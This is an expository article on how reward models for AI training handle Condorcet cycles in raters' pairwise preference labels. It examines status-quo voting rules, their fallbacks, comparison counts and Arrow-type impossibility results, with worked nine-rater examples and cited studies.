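# Using a status-quo option to resolve Condorcet cycles in preference labels for AI training

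## How labels from many raters come to form a cycle

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard method for making a language model behave as people want. After the model has learned to predict text from a very large collection of documents, its developer hires people to compare pairs of responses and trains the model further to give the kind they prefer. People often disagree, so the training has to combine conflicting choices into a single verdict, as an election does with votes. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of such collective decisions. One of its oldest findings, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in the 1780s, is that majority preferences can form a cycle, in which most people prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. No option then beats all the others, so majority rule alone does not pick a winner.

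Some voting rules resolve a cycle using another option, the status quo, which stays in force if the voters choose nothing to replace it. Whether such a rule could work on the labels used to train language models depends first on what those labels are, how cycles form in them, and how often.

### From comparisons to a reward score

A rater is a person, or a model standing in for one, who reads a prompt with two responses and records which is better as a pairwise label. The criteria raters use depend on their instructions. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a project that instructed 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to rely solely on their own opinions and preferences. Other projects ask which response is more "helpful". Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues point out in *Position* (2026) that one rater may take this word to mean informative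 and another emotionally supportive. Some projects have raters rank several responses at once, and developers often break these rankings up into pairwise labels.

The developer next fits a reward model: a program that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out the usual recipe, which rests on a formula called the Bradley–Terry model. Write s(y) for the score of response y. The formula gives the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers y to another response z as

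1 / (1 + e^(−(s(y) − s(z))))

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and a response that leads by one point has about a 73 percent chance. The developer fits the reward model by adjusting its scores to make the raters' labels as probable as possible. Finally, the developer trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier version. That version has usually gone through supervised fine-tuning, which is training on written examples of good responses.

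The recipe does not depend on who gave which label. Halpern and colleagues observe that it treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around one true ranking. Some developers also take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the scores, which discards the size of the majority.

### Nine raters and no winner

Some terms from voting theory apply directly to preference labels. A candidate is a response that the developer might train the model to give. A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in a pairwise majority vote. A Condorcet cycle occurs when majorities prefer, for example, A to B, B to C, and C to A. The margin of one option over another is the number of raters who prefer the first minus the number who prefer the second.

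Suppose nine raters compare three candidates, A, B and C, and a fourth response, r, which is the default: the model keeps giving r unless one of the candidates replaces it. The prompt might come from someone who wonders whether to leave a steady job and write a novel. A encourages the plan, B lists considerations on both sides, C advises against it, and r is a vague reply that nobody likes much. The raters rank the four responses as follows, best first:

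- four raters: A, B, r, C
- three raters: B, C, r, A
- two raters: C, A, r, B

None of these orders is strange. The two raters in the last group, for instance, want a definite answer and would rather have the wrong one than a list. Each rater labels every pair in line with his or her own ranking, and counting the labels gives these results:

| Pair | Raters for the first | Raters for the second | Margin of the first |
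|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 6 | 3 | +3 |
| B against C | 7 | 2 | +5 |
| C against A | 5 | 4 | +1 |
| r against A | 3 | 6 | −3 |
| r against B | 2 | 7 | −5 |
| r against C | 4 | 5 | −1 |

A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The default loses to all three, so there is no Condorcet winner. No rater's own ranking is circular, but the majorities form a cycle because a different coalition makes up each one: the groups of four and two put A over B, the groups of four and three put B over C, and the groups of three and two put C over A. A cycle requires at least three different rankings. If the raters formed only two camps, every majority would match the larger camp's ranking.

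A single reward score cannot reproduce such a result, because A would need a higher score than B, B a higher score than C, and C a higher score than A, which is impossible. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that if no pair ends in a tie, some set of scores agrees with every majority if and only if the majorities contain no cycle. This result does not depend on the Bradley–Terry formula, since it requires only that the majority's choice in each pair get the higher score. The paper also shows that any longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so checking triples is enough to detect any cycle.

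The Bradley–Terry formula can measure how badly scores fit these results. It requires the difference between two responses' scores to equal the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one to the other. The 6–3 result therefore requires s(A) − s(B) = log 2, or about 0.69, the 7–2 result requires s(B) − s(C) = 1.25, and the 5–4 result requires s(C) − s(A) = 0.22. The three differences must add up to zero, because each score is added once and subtracted once, but the required values add up to 2.17. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) works through a similar example and proves that sums of this kind set a lower bound on the error of any reward score. A cruder reward model can hide the cycle if its internal representation does not distinguish A from C, because it then gives them the same score and treats the 5–4 result as a tie.

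When the labels form a cycle, training still produces compromise scores. It therefore acts as a voting rule, possibly one that nobody meant to adopt.

### Conflict, inconsistency and chance

The cycle in the example comes from real disagreement between people with settled views. The same majorities could have other causes, which would need a different remedy.

Even a single rater's labels can form a cycle. Someone with no preferences who labels three pairs by tossing a coin will produce a cycle one time in four, since two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. The chance is the same for the majority labels of an odd-sized panel of such raters, because each majority is also a coin toss. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that labels without a stable preference behind them are common, especially on questions of value. They cite decades of survey research, including a 1964 study by the political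 scientist Philip Converse, who found only weak correlations between people's answers to the same political questions at different times. In their own analysis of two feedback datasets, leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgment of harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. These judgments were of single items, not pairs, so they don't show how often cycles occur, but they do show that a majority can depend on raters who would answer differently if asked again.

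Chance also affects whether a cycle appears, because a panel is a small sample from a larger population. In the example, C beats A by one vote. If one of the five raters who preferred C had preferred A instead, A would have beaten every other option and the cycle would have disappeared. If 55 percent of the population prefer A to C, a random panel of nine would still have a majority for C about 38 percent of the time, and a panel of 99 about 16 percent of the time. The result also depends on where the panel comes from. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, reanalysed MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts labelled every pair. On 2,885 pairs, the crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the experts, but the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2 percent of those pairs. Reversing a single majority can create or remove a cycle, so some cycles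 may result from the developer's choice of raters.

To tell these cases apart, a developer needs the same raters to label all three pairs in a triple, and a record of who gave which label. The developer can then check whether any rater's own choices are circular, but can detect inconsistency over time only by showing raters some pairs again in a later session. Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend including equivalent items in different wording, to catch preferences that people make up on the spot, and randomising the order, to catch raters who answer carelessly. The only way to reduce the effect of chance is to use more raters per pair.

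Few public datasets meet these conditions. Jha tried to extend his analysis to PRISM and HelpSteer2, two other well-known datasets, but could not. Each PRISM conversation has one participant, so no two people judge the same item, and HelpSteer2 contains averaged scores with no data on individual raters. If a dataset has one label per pair, a cycle formed by three labels from three different raters might reflect disagreement, confusion or chance, and no analysis of that dataset can determine which. A dataset with only two responses per prompt cannot contain a cycle, however many raters it has. MultiPref, with four labels per pair, is among the better datasets, but its two experts disagree on 50.1 percent of items, and four raters can tie.

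### How often cycles occur

Researchers who propose new training methods sometimes assume that human preferences form cycles. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) refers to "the cyclic nature of human preferences" and cites, among other work, a 1969 paper by the psychologist Amos Tversky. But Tversky studied circular choices by individuals, whereas majorities can be circular even when each person's choices are consistent. Theory and data give rather different impressions of how common circular majorities are.

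The strongest theoretical result is again from Liu and colleagues. They consider m raters who each rank n responses, with rankings drawn at random. In the simplest version every ranking is equally likely. With at least three raters and three responses, the probability that the majorities contain a cycle is then at least

1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. A second version lets some responses be more popular than others, within fixed bounds, and arrives at the same expression with constants that depend on those bounds and on the number of raters. The quantity that has to grow is n, the number of responses. Three raters are enough, and hiring more of them does not by itself push the probability towards one. (Dong and colleagues cite the theorem as a statement about a growing pool of annotators, which is a mistake.) When there are only three responses, cycles are far from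 certain. Liu and colleagues estimate by simulation that about 6 percent of the possible ways to divide a population among the six rankings produce one.

The theorem may be a poor guide to real labels. It covers a cycle anywhere among the n responses, even one whose members all lose to a better response. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses in which the fourth beats all three members of a cycle. Choosing a response depends on whether a Condorcet winner exists, and the probability of that falls much more slowly as n grows than the probability of having no cycle. In their random model, this probability shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−0.5) with three raters and n^(−0.8) with nine. The model also assumes that raters' rankings are independent draws in which even the best-liked response has only a limited advantage over the worst. This fits poorly when people compare a correct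 answer with a garbled one. Labelled datasets also usually contain only a handful of responses per prompt, far from the large-n limit that the theorem describes. That limit is more relevant to the trained AI model, which can produce an effectively unlimited number of different responses.

Real electorates nearly always have a Condorcet winner. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, went through four collections of ranked ballots:

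| Collection | Contests | With a Condorcet winner | Average options | Average voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 538 | 536 | 5 | 70,794 |
| Scottish councils | 1,070 | 1,056 | 7 | 5,125 |
| Australia | 328 | 328 | 6 | 48,475 |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 16,425 | 9 | 33 |

(The averages for the online polls cover only polls with a winner.) Of the 1,936 contests in the first three rows, 16 had no Condorcet winner. One was a 2022 school board race in Oakland, California, which formed a cycle like the one in the nine-rater example. Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46.

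By contrast, more than a quarter of the online polls had no Condorcet winner. Some of these were ties, which happen easily in small groups, so this figure is not the rate of cycles. Still, a few dozen people choosing among nine options resemble a panel of raters more closely than the voters of a Scottish council ward do.

*TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of how often raters' majority preferences form cycles. Panels of five professional designers compared images that four AI models had made from the same prompt, with each designer judging all six pairs. The study covered nine criteria, such as typography and colour harmony, with 80 prompts for each. The majorities formed a cycle on 6.2 to 15 percent of prompts, depending on the criterion, compared with 21.1 percent expected from five people ranking at random. No individual designer's choices contained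 a circular triple, so the cycles came from combining the choices of consistent people, as in the nine-rater example. When the researchers cut other datasets down to five raters and four items, they found cycle rates of 6.0 percent for crowd rankings of AI-generated images, 10.7 percent for kinds of sushi and 14.6 percent for films.

Zhu and colleagues conclude from the low rates that the designers share a weak common ranking and do not fall into factions with opposed tastes. But low rates don't rule out opposed factions, since two such factions produce no cycles. The rates are also uncertain, because about half of the pairs split three to two and a larger panel might well have removed some of the cycles or revealed others.

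There is less evidence for text, but data that could be used for a count do exist. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) tests reward models on data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements for groups to deliberate on. The data cover 2,710 groups of five people, each ranking four AI-written statements. Before fitting the scores, the method deletes enough majority comparisons to break any cycle, so counting the deletions would give a first idea of how common cycles are. Replacing people with AI judges does not remove the problem. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports circular choices at rates of 4.7 to 15.3 percent for three language models, and *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that a single model may mix several consistent rankings, much as a panel does. If text resembles pictures,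 a developer with five raters and four responses per prompt should expect a cycle on about one prompt in ten. That is a guess from related data, and it would change with the size of the panel, the number of responses and the kind of question.

### A default option

Legislatures face the same problem when three bills beat one another in a cycle, but their members can also compare each bill with the existing law, which stays in force if no bill passes. Raters can likewise compare each candidate with a default response, r. In the nine-rater example, all three candidates beat r, A by a margin of 3, B by 5 and C by 1. Because these margins are all measured against r, they rank the candidates B, A, C, even though the majorities among A, B and C form a cycle. A different default might have given a different order.

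## How a status-quo rule picks a winner

Voting theorists have proposed several ways to settle a cycle using the status quo, including ordering the candidates by their margins over it. Richelson (1984), in *Social choice and the status quo*, looked for voting rules that would not leave a majority of voters worse off, meaning rules that never replace the status quo with an option that would lose to it in a head-to-head majority vote. Shapiro and Talmon built a family of rules on this idea in *Incorporating Reality into Social Choice* (2018) and a longer paper, *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2019). They call the status quo "Reality" and capitalize it because they treat it as a variable, which changes to the new proposal each time a society adopts one.

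Shapiro and Talmon base their case for giving the status quo a special role on votes on a single proposal, where people can always keep things as they are by voting No. They see no reason to take that right away when there are several proposals. Whoever draws up a list without the status quo has already decided that something must change, whatever the voters think. Even friends voting on restaurants, they argue, should be able to vote for staying at home. For elections, where leaving a post empty may not be realistic, they cite Charles Dodgson (better known as Lewis Carroll), who suggested adding a fictitious protest candidate to the ballot.

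A pairwise label between two new responses leaves the same gap, because it does not show whether either improves on what the model already produces. A status-quo rule fills the gap by having raters compare every candidate with the status quo as well, and then works in two stages. It discards the candidates that fail to beat the status quo, and it chooses among the rest, with a fallback in case they form a cycle. (Arrow's impossibility theorem, the best-known limit on voting rules, changes when one option is always available, as Gibbard, Hylland and Weymark showed in *Arrow's Theorem with a fixed feasible alternative* (1987).)

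### Screening against the status quo

A candidate is viable if more raters prefer it to the status quo than prefer the status quo to it. A candidate that ties with the status quo is not viable. If no candidate is viable, the status quo stays.

Richelson's own example, which Shapiro and Talmon reprint, has nine voters, three proposals a, b and c, and a status quo s. The voters rank them as follows, best first:

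- three voters: a, s, b, c
- four voters: c, s, a, b
- two voters: b, s, c, a

The three proposals form a cycle, since a beats b 7–2, b beats c 5–4, and c beats a 6–3. But the status quo, s, beats a 6–3, b 7–2 and c 5–4, even though it is nobody's favourite. No proposal is viable, so the screening discards all three and s stays. Under plurality voting, in which each voter names one favourite, c would win with four votes, even though five of the nine voters prefer s to c.

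This is a better argument for putting the status quo on the ballot than for screening itself. Since s beats everything else, it is a Condorcet winner, and any rule that always elects Condorcet winners would also keep it. If the organisers leave s off the ballot, the voters face a cycle with no obvious way out, even though a majority prefers s to each of the three proposals.

Screening makes more of a difference when the status quo is part of a cycle. Suppose that r beats A, A beats B, and B beats r. There is no Condorcet winner, but A is not viable because it loses to r, so B wins as the only viable candidate. Longer cycles that include r break in the same way, because r beats the next option in the cycle and screening removes that option. Every remaining candidate beats r, so r cannot be part of any cycle that remains.

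The outcome can still look odd. In the example just given, B wins because A lost to r, even though a majority prefers A to B. Shapiro and Talmon's 2018 version would have kept r, because it kept the status quo whenever it belonged to the top cycle, the smallest group of options whose members each beat every option outside the group. Here the top cycle contains all three options. The 2019 version, which first screens options against the status quo, is therefore more likely to replace it.

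If there is a Condorcet winner, the rule picks it. A winning candidate beats r, so it survives screening, and it also beats every other survivor. If the winner is r, no candidate is viable and r stays. The fallback therefore matters only when majorities form a cycle, which the professional designers' image preferences did on at most 15 percent of prompts. On the rest, whatever the default, either one image would have beaten all the other survivors or no image would have survived.

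### Five fallbacks

In the nine-rater example, A, B and C all beat r, so screening removes none of them and the cycle remains. Shapiro and Talmon list five ways to proceed when no viable candidate beats all the others:

| Fallback | What the rule chooses | Result for the nine raters |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | The status quo | r |
| Permissive | Any viable candidate | A, B or C |
| Margin over status quo | The viable candidate with the largest margin over the status quo | B |
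| Distance | The viable candidate closest to the status quo, by some measure of distance | Depends on the measure |
| Tournament solution | A viable candidate from the set that some standard method selects, using only who beats whom | A, B or C |

Shapiro and Talmon describe the conservative rule as "a safe, albeit conservative, bet". It keeps the status quo if voters cannot agree on a replacement. That makes sense when change is expensive or hard to reverse, as when a town votes on where to move its hospital. It makes less sense for the vague reply r, which loses to every candidate. All nine raters rank r third out of four, so picking A, B or C at random would give each rater a two-in-three chance of a response they prefer to r. A rater who strongly dislikes the remaining candidate might still refuse that gamble, but rankings do not show how strong a dislike is.

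The permissive rule accepts any survivor, so the developer has to choose one by lot or by some fixed order. The margin-over-status-quo rule picks B, which has the largest margin.

Yet A beats B 6–3. The results differ because four raters rank both A and B above r. Their comparisons with r count equally for A and B, so their preference for A over B does not affect which has the larger margin over r. Only the other five raters affect that. Three of them put B above r but not A, and two put A above r but not B. Any choice from a cycle overrules some majority, but choosing A would have overruled the five raters who prefer C to A, while choosing B overrules the six who prefer A to B.

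The margin rule is closely related to approval voting, in which voters tick every option they approve of and the option with the most ticks wins. Shapiro and Talmon (2018) observe that nobody has settled what a tick means, and propose that it mean "I prefer this to the status quo". Under that definition, the margin rule is an approval vote, and raters would only need to say whether they prefer each candidate to the status quo.

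The margin rule has a weakness that the nine-rater example does not show. Suppose the developer adds a fourth candidate, D, which is r with a spelling mistake corrected. Every rater ranks D immediately above r, so D beats r 9–0 but loses to A, B and C by the same votes as r does. All four candidates are viable, and none beats all the others, because A, B and C still form a cycle. The fallback therefore applies, and D wins with a margin of 9 over r, although it loses to every other candidate.

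This happens because the 2019 definition compares the margins of all viable candidates, including any outside the top cycle. The 2018 definition compares margins only within the top cycle, here A, B and C, so it would still choose B. A developer who adopted the 2019 definition could end up training a model to make trivial corrections whenever raters disagree about anything larger.

The distance fallback needs no further votes. Shapiro and Talmon have in mind decisions such as budgets, where the distance between two budgets could be the total cost of the items that appear in only one of them. The choice of measure is less obvious for responses. Counting changed words would favour D, the corrected copy of r. Comparing how definite a position each response contains would probably favour B, which lists considerations on both sides and so is closer to the vague r than A or C is. For whole models,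 the usual measure is the KL divergence, which many developers already use to penalise drift during training. Whatever the measure, this fallback favours small changes over popular ones, which suits a developer who distrusts large changes.

A tournament solution uses only the record of who beats whom and ignores the size of the majorities. *Query Complexity of Tournament Solutions* (Dey, 2016) defines several, including the top cycle, the Copeland set, and the uncovered set. The Copeland set contains the options with the most wins. The uncovered set leaves out any option that some rival "covers", meaning that the rival beats both it and everything it beats. None of these picks a single winner from a three-way cycle. Dey notes that any method that ignores the options' names must select every member of a perfectly symmetric cycle. Renaming A as B, B as C, and C as A leaves the record of wins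 unchanged, so the method has no basis for selecting one without the others.

When there are more survivors, a tournament solution can narrow the field. All three methods would exclude D, for example, and the developer could then compare the margins of A, B and C. Shapiro and Talmon (2019) chose not to pursue tournament solutions, partly because they expected only a marginal benefit and partly because these methods need more comparisons between candidates. The exclusion of D suggests that the benefit is sometimes more than marginal.

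### The amendment procedure

A developer with many candidates per prompt may not be able to pay raters to compare every pair. Shapiro and Talmon therefore adapt a method that legislatures use for amendments and that the philosopher Ramon Llull described in 1299. Grofman describes the usual form in *Some Notes on Voting Schemes and the Will of the Majority*. A committee votes between two proposals, then between the winner and a third, and so on until one is left. Its last vote is between that proposal and the status quo.

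This procedure finds the Condorcet winner, if there is one, when members vote according to their true preferences. But it does not detect cycles. Grofman describes a committee of three whose preferences over x, y and z form a cycle, with each proposal preferred to the status quo by two votes to one. Whichever proposal enters last wins, so a chair who sets the order can choose the winner. Leaving the status quo until last can also block a change that would otherwise have passed. If the status quo, r, beats A, A beats B, and B beats r, then A eliminates B and loses to r, so the status quo stays even though a majority preferred B to it.

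Shapiro and Talmon move the comparison with the status quo to the beginning and add a check at the end:

1. Raters compare each candidate with the status quo. The developer discards those that do not win, and keeps the status quo if none is left.
2. The developer puts the survivors in any order. Raters compare the first with the second, then the winner with the next in line, until they have been through the whole list.
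3. Raters compare the final winner with each survivor it has not yet met. If it beats them all, it is the Condorcet winner among the viable candidates, and the developer chooses it.
4. If it fails to beat one of them, the developer applies the chosen fallback.

Checking only the final winner in step 3 is enough because a Condorcet winner among the survivors would win every comparison it entered in step 2 and so would be the final winner. If the final winner fails the check, there is no Condorcet winner among the survivors. In the nine-rater example, all three candidates pass step 1. With the order A, B, C, A beats B in step 2 and then loses to C. Step 3 then compares C with B, and B wins 7–2, so there is no Condorcet winner. The conservative rule therefore keeps r, while the margin rule chooses B.

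With 16 candidates, step 1 takes 16 comparisons. If all of them survive, step 2 takes 15. Step 3 takes at most 14, since the final winner has already beaten at least one survivor. The total is at most 45, whereas comparing every pair of the 17 options would take 136. A panel of nine raters would supply at most 405 labels instead of 1,224. In general, n candidates need at most 3n − 3 comparisons instead of n(n + 1)/2. At that maximum, the rule saves no comparisons with three candidates and only one with four.

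A knockout bracket needs slightly fewer comparisons than a single line. The winner of a 16-option bracket has already faced four opponents, so checking it against the rest takes 11 more comparisons, and the total falls to 42. Dey reports, from earlier work, that no method can guarantee finding a Condorcet winner among n options in fewer than 2n − ⌊log₂ n⌋ − 2 comparisons. For 16 survivors that is 26, which equals the bracket's 15 matches plus the 11 checks.

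The number of votes saved depends on the fallback. The conservative and permissive rules need no more votes, and neither does the margin rule, because raters have already compared every candidate with r in step 1. Tournament solutions can need many more. Dey proves that finding the Copeland set may require comparing every pair, and that for the top cycle and the uncovered set, the worst-case number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of options. If the top cycle is small, far fewer are enough. A developer who wants to keep candidates like D from winning may therefore have to collect more votes.

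These counts also ignore sampling error, and a close contest needs many more raters than a lopsided one. Verzelen (2026) designed a method for finding a Condorcet winner from noisy comparisons that improves on earlier guarantees, partly by using informative contests between options other than the winner. But the method assumes that a Condorcet winner exists, and a status-quo rule needs its fallback exactly when there isn't one. Raters can do all of step 1 in one batch, but each comparison in step 2 depends on the result of the one before, which is awkward for a developer who sends out labelling work in bulk.

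Shapiro and Talmon's 2018 paper describes another procedure, Iterated Approval Voting. Voters compare every option with the status quo, and the option that beats it by the largest margin replaces it. The other options that beat the old status quo then face the new one, and this repeats until nothing beats the status quo. In simulations with random preferences, the procedure needed fewer than six comparisons on average for four options, and fewer than twice the number of options for up to 12 options. For the nine raters, it would choose A after five comparisons. B has the largest margin over r and replaces it. A then beats B, while C loses to B and is eliminated, so C never faces A, although C would have beaten A.

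### Are comparisons with the status quo more reliable?

The margin rule sets aside the majorities among the candidates and relies on the comparisons with r. Shapiro and Talmon defend this on psychological grounds. Every option except the status quo is hypothetical, they argue, and people find it easier to compare a hypothetical state with the one they live in than to compare two hypothetical states. They add a calculation. If a voter misjudges each pair of hypothetical states with probability p, the chance that he or she makes no mistake in a cycle of z states is

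(1 − p)^z

With p at 10 percent, this is 73 percent for a cycle of three and 35 percent for a cycle of ten.

The formula alone is weak support for the margin rule. Measuring the margins of z candidates also takes z comparisons, one of each candidate against r. If a voter misjudges each of these with probability q, the chance of making no mistake is (1 − q)^z, which falls just as fast if q equals p. The argument therefore depends on whether q is smaller than p.

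The formula also describes a single voter, while a cycle is made up of majorities, and a majority can be right even if some voters are wrong. The relevant measure is how many mistakes it would take to change the result. In the nine-rater example, seven raters prefer B to r and six prefer A to r, so changing one label could make A and B tie. The 6–3 majority for A over B would survive any single change. The margin rule also still depends on the comparisons that are supposed to be unreliable, since they decide whether the fallback applies at all. Changing one label from C to A would end the cycle and let A win outright, whatever the margins over r.

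Some evidence suggests that q is smaller than p when the status quo is something people have experienced. Hess and Rose (2009), in *Should reference alternatives in pivot design SC surveys be treated differently?*, analysed interviews with 205 drivers in Sydney. Each driver chose 16 times between a trip they had recently made and two invented ones. The statistical model explained these choices by travel time, cost and similar features, and left the rest to a random term. The variance of that term was about 1.6 (π²/6, a value fixed by convention) for the real trip and about 3.9 (π²/6 + 1.5²) for each invented one.

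The difference has a smaller effect on comparisons, because each comparison involves the random terms of both routes. If these terms are independent, the standard deviation of the noise is only about 19 percent greater when drivers compare two invented routes than when they compare the real trip with an invented one. As a rough illustration, if drivers would misjudge a difference 10 percent of the time when one route is real, they would misjudge it about 14 percent of the time when both are invented. Some of this noise may reflect features of the routes that the model left out, rather than mistakes.

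Hess and Rose suggest two possible causes. One is that the drivers knew the real trip from experience. The other, which doesn't depend on the trip being real, is that it stayed the same through all 16 choices while the invented routes changed.

Familiarity can also bias a comparison. The Sydney drivers chose their real trip more often than its time and cost would explain. *Dispersion-induced status quo bias in pivot-designed choice experiment* (Cevenini, Notaro and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect among 202 Italians who fish for tuna as a hobby. Each made 12 choices between fishing trips. They chose the status quo 41 percent of the time when it was "your usual trip" and 25 percent of the time when it was "not to go fishing", partly because people who fish for fun would rather go than stay at home. More tellingly, the fishers stuck to their usual trip more often when the invented trips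 were very different from it, even after the model accounted for each trip's features. This effect did not appear when the status quo was staying at home. If the same holds for other familiar defaults, a status-quo rule would penalise unusual candidates. Fewer would pass the screening, and those that did would have smaller margins.

Raters who compare responses are in a different position from these drivers and fishers. The default r is a text on a screen, like A, B and C, and a rater can read all four in full. The effect of following the advice is still hypothetical, for r as much as for the others, since nobody on the panel has kept or left a job because of it. *The Use of Hypothetical Baselines in Stated Preference Surveys* (Whittington and Adamowicz, 2011) discusses surveys that describe a "current" state of affairs that is deliberately not the actual one, and ask people to make choices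 relative to it. Telling raters that r is the current response has much the same effect. For a panel reading unfamiliar texts, there is no obvious reason to expect q to be smaller than p.

Part of the argument might still apply. A rater who compares r with several candidates rereads r each time, which could make the judgments more consistent, as repetition may have done for the drivers. Someone who has used a model daily for months may also know its usual answers well, but would probably share the fishers' attachment to the familiar.

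*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from a setting where every option is a text, though the judges were language models, not people. Five judges compared every pair of 22 models on their responses to each of 750 prompts. The study then tested how the models would have ranked if each had been compared only with a single anchor. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge and the mid-ranked Gemma 3 27B Instruct as the anchor, the ranking disagreed with the full comparison on about 2 percent of model pairs. With the same judge, the disagreement was about 9 percent when the anchor was o3, the strongest model, and nearly the same when it was the low-ranked Llama 4 Maverick.

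Extreme anchors do badly because many of the comparisons cannot separate the candidates. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so those results don't show which of the losers was better. Across all pairs of models, 55 percent of the comparisons with o3 were uninformative in this way. The same problem occurs on a small scale with the four raters who put both A and B above r. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that it takes 617 informative comparisons to detect that one model is slightly better than another, winning 55 percent of them. If the anchor is o3, that means 1,372 comparisons in all. A lead of seven raters to six is very weak evidence by that standard.

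The reliability of a comparison with an anchor therefore depends on how good the anchor is relative to the candidates, and a default that a developer hopes to improve on may well be worse than all of them. If r were gibberish, A, B and C would each beat it 9–0, and the margin rule would have to break a three-way tie. Shapiro and Talmon accept an arbitrary choice here because, they argue, voters would be equally happy to move from the status quo to any of the tied options. But equal margins show only that the same number of raters would welcome each change, and the raters would still have clear preferences among A, B and C.

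Repeat sessions with the same raters would test the reliability argument directly. If raters reverse their choices as often on pairs with r as on pairs without it, the best remaining argument for the margin rule is that it needs no extra comparisons.

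## What the rule can and cannot guarantee

Experiments can test whether raters judge comparisons with the default more reliably. Social choice theorists usually study something else, which is what a voting rule guarantees whatever the voters prefer. These guarantees matter to a developer who will apply one rule to thousands of prompts without checking each result. The developer also needs to know which guarantees no rule can combine, because they will have to choose among them.

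### Arrow's theorem for menus

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved the best-known result of this kind while he was still a graduate student, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014). His original version is about ranking all the options. Another version, which suits preference labels better, is about choosing from a menu, meaning the set of options available on a particular occasion. The rule takes a menu and the raters' rankings, and picks one or more options from the menu. Le Breton and Weymark (2002), in *Arrovian Social Choice Theory on Economic Domains*, give four conditions for such a rule:

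- **Consistency** (they call it Arrow's Choice Axiom): if the menu shrinks and some of the options that the rule chose are still on it, the rule chooses exactly those.
- **Independence**: the choice depends only on how the raters rank the options on the menu.
- **The Pareto condition**: the rule never chooses an option if every rater prefers another option on the menu.
- **No dictator**: there is no rater whose favourites on the menu always include whatever the rule chooses.

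Arrow's theorem shows that with three or more options, no rule meets all four conditions if it must work for every finite menu and every combination of rankings.

The nine raters show why majority voting fails. With r set aside for the moment, if the rule picks an option from the menu of A, B and C, consistency requires it to pick that option again from each pair that includes it. But the three options form a cycle, so each one loses to one of the others.

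The general proof uses rankings. If every pair of options can be a menu, a consistent rule always chooses the option on the menu that is highest in a single collective ranking. Independence then means that the order of any two options in this ranking depends only on how the raters compare those two. Arrow's original theorem shows that such a ranking, if it also respects unanimous preferences, must follow the strict preferences of one rater.

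Arrow called the conditions "value judgments", and a developer is free to reject one or to assume instead that raters never hold certain combinations of rankings. Suppose the options lie along a line, and each rater has an ideal point on it and likes options less the further they lie from that point in either direction. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that the majorities of an odd-sized panel then never form a cycle. But a developer can't stop raters from breaking this pattern by ranking a middle option last. In the example, A, B and C run from encouragement to discouragement, and two raters break the pattern by ranking them C, A, B. If they had ranked them C, B, A, then B would have beaten A 5–4 and C 7–2.

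### One option on every menu

Under a status-quo rule, the default r is always available, so the smallest menu that contains both A and B is A, B and r. Independence therefore allows the choice between A and B to depend on where the raters rank r. Gibbard, Hylland and Weymark proved in 1987 that this extra information is enough to meet all four conditions. Their rule also meets a stronger Pareto condition, rejecting an option whenever some rater prefers another option on the menu and no rater has the opposite preference.

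The escape from Arrow's impossibility depends on one particular option being on every menu. Excluding two-option menus is not enough. Le Breton and Weymark describe a 1982 theorem by Grether and Plott showing that the impossibility still holds when only large menus are allowed, meaning all those with at least k options, where k is smaller than the total number of options.

The rule that Gibbard, Hylland and Weymark constructed has three steps:

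1. Each rater gives one point to every option that he or she prefers to r, minus one to every option that he or she likes less than r, and zero to the rest. The rule keeps the options with the highest total.
2. If several options tie, the rule keeps those with the fewest negative votes.
3. If there is still a tie, the rule goes through the raters in a fixed order. The first rater's favourites among the tied options stay in, then the second rater's favourites among those, and so on.

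An option's total is its margin over r, so r has a total of zero. For the nine raters, the totals are 5 for B, 3 for A and 1 for C, so the rule chooses B. The rule still chooses B if the developer withdraws C, and it chooses A if the developer withdraws B. The rule is consistent because neither an option's total nor its number of negative votes depends on which other options are available.

If no rater declares a tie with r, the second step matters only when a candidate's total is zero, for instance with four raters for it and four against. This is because two candidates with equal totals also have equal numbers of negative votes. When a candidate's total is zero, the step keeps r, which has no negative votes. In the smallest case, with two raters and one candidate, the step also prevents a dictatorship. Whenever the two raters disagree, the candidate and r both have a total of zero, and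 without the second step the first rater would always get their way.

Meeting the four conditions doesn't make a rule good. Suppose two options are on every menu, as when a legislature always considers both the motion and the status quo. Le Breton and Weymark describe a rule, also from the 1987 work, that selects one voter based on how the voters compare these two options. The selected voter's ranking then decides everything. If each voter is selected under some pattern of comparisons, there is no dictator in Arrow's sense and the rule meets all four conditions, but few people would call it fair.

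### Why one rater has to break ties

The points rule treats raters alike in its first two steps but not in its third, where the first rater in the order has more influence than the others. It therefore lacks anonymity, the property that the result does not depend on which rater gave which labels. Gibbard, Hylland and Weymark proved that no rule can satisfy all four of consistency, independence, the Pareto condition and anonymity if there are at least three options besides the default and they can appear on the menu in any combination.

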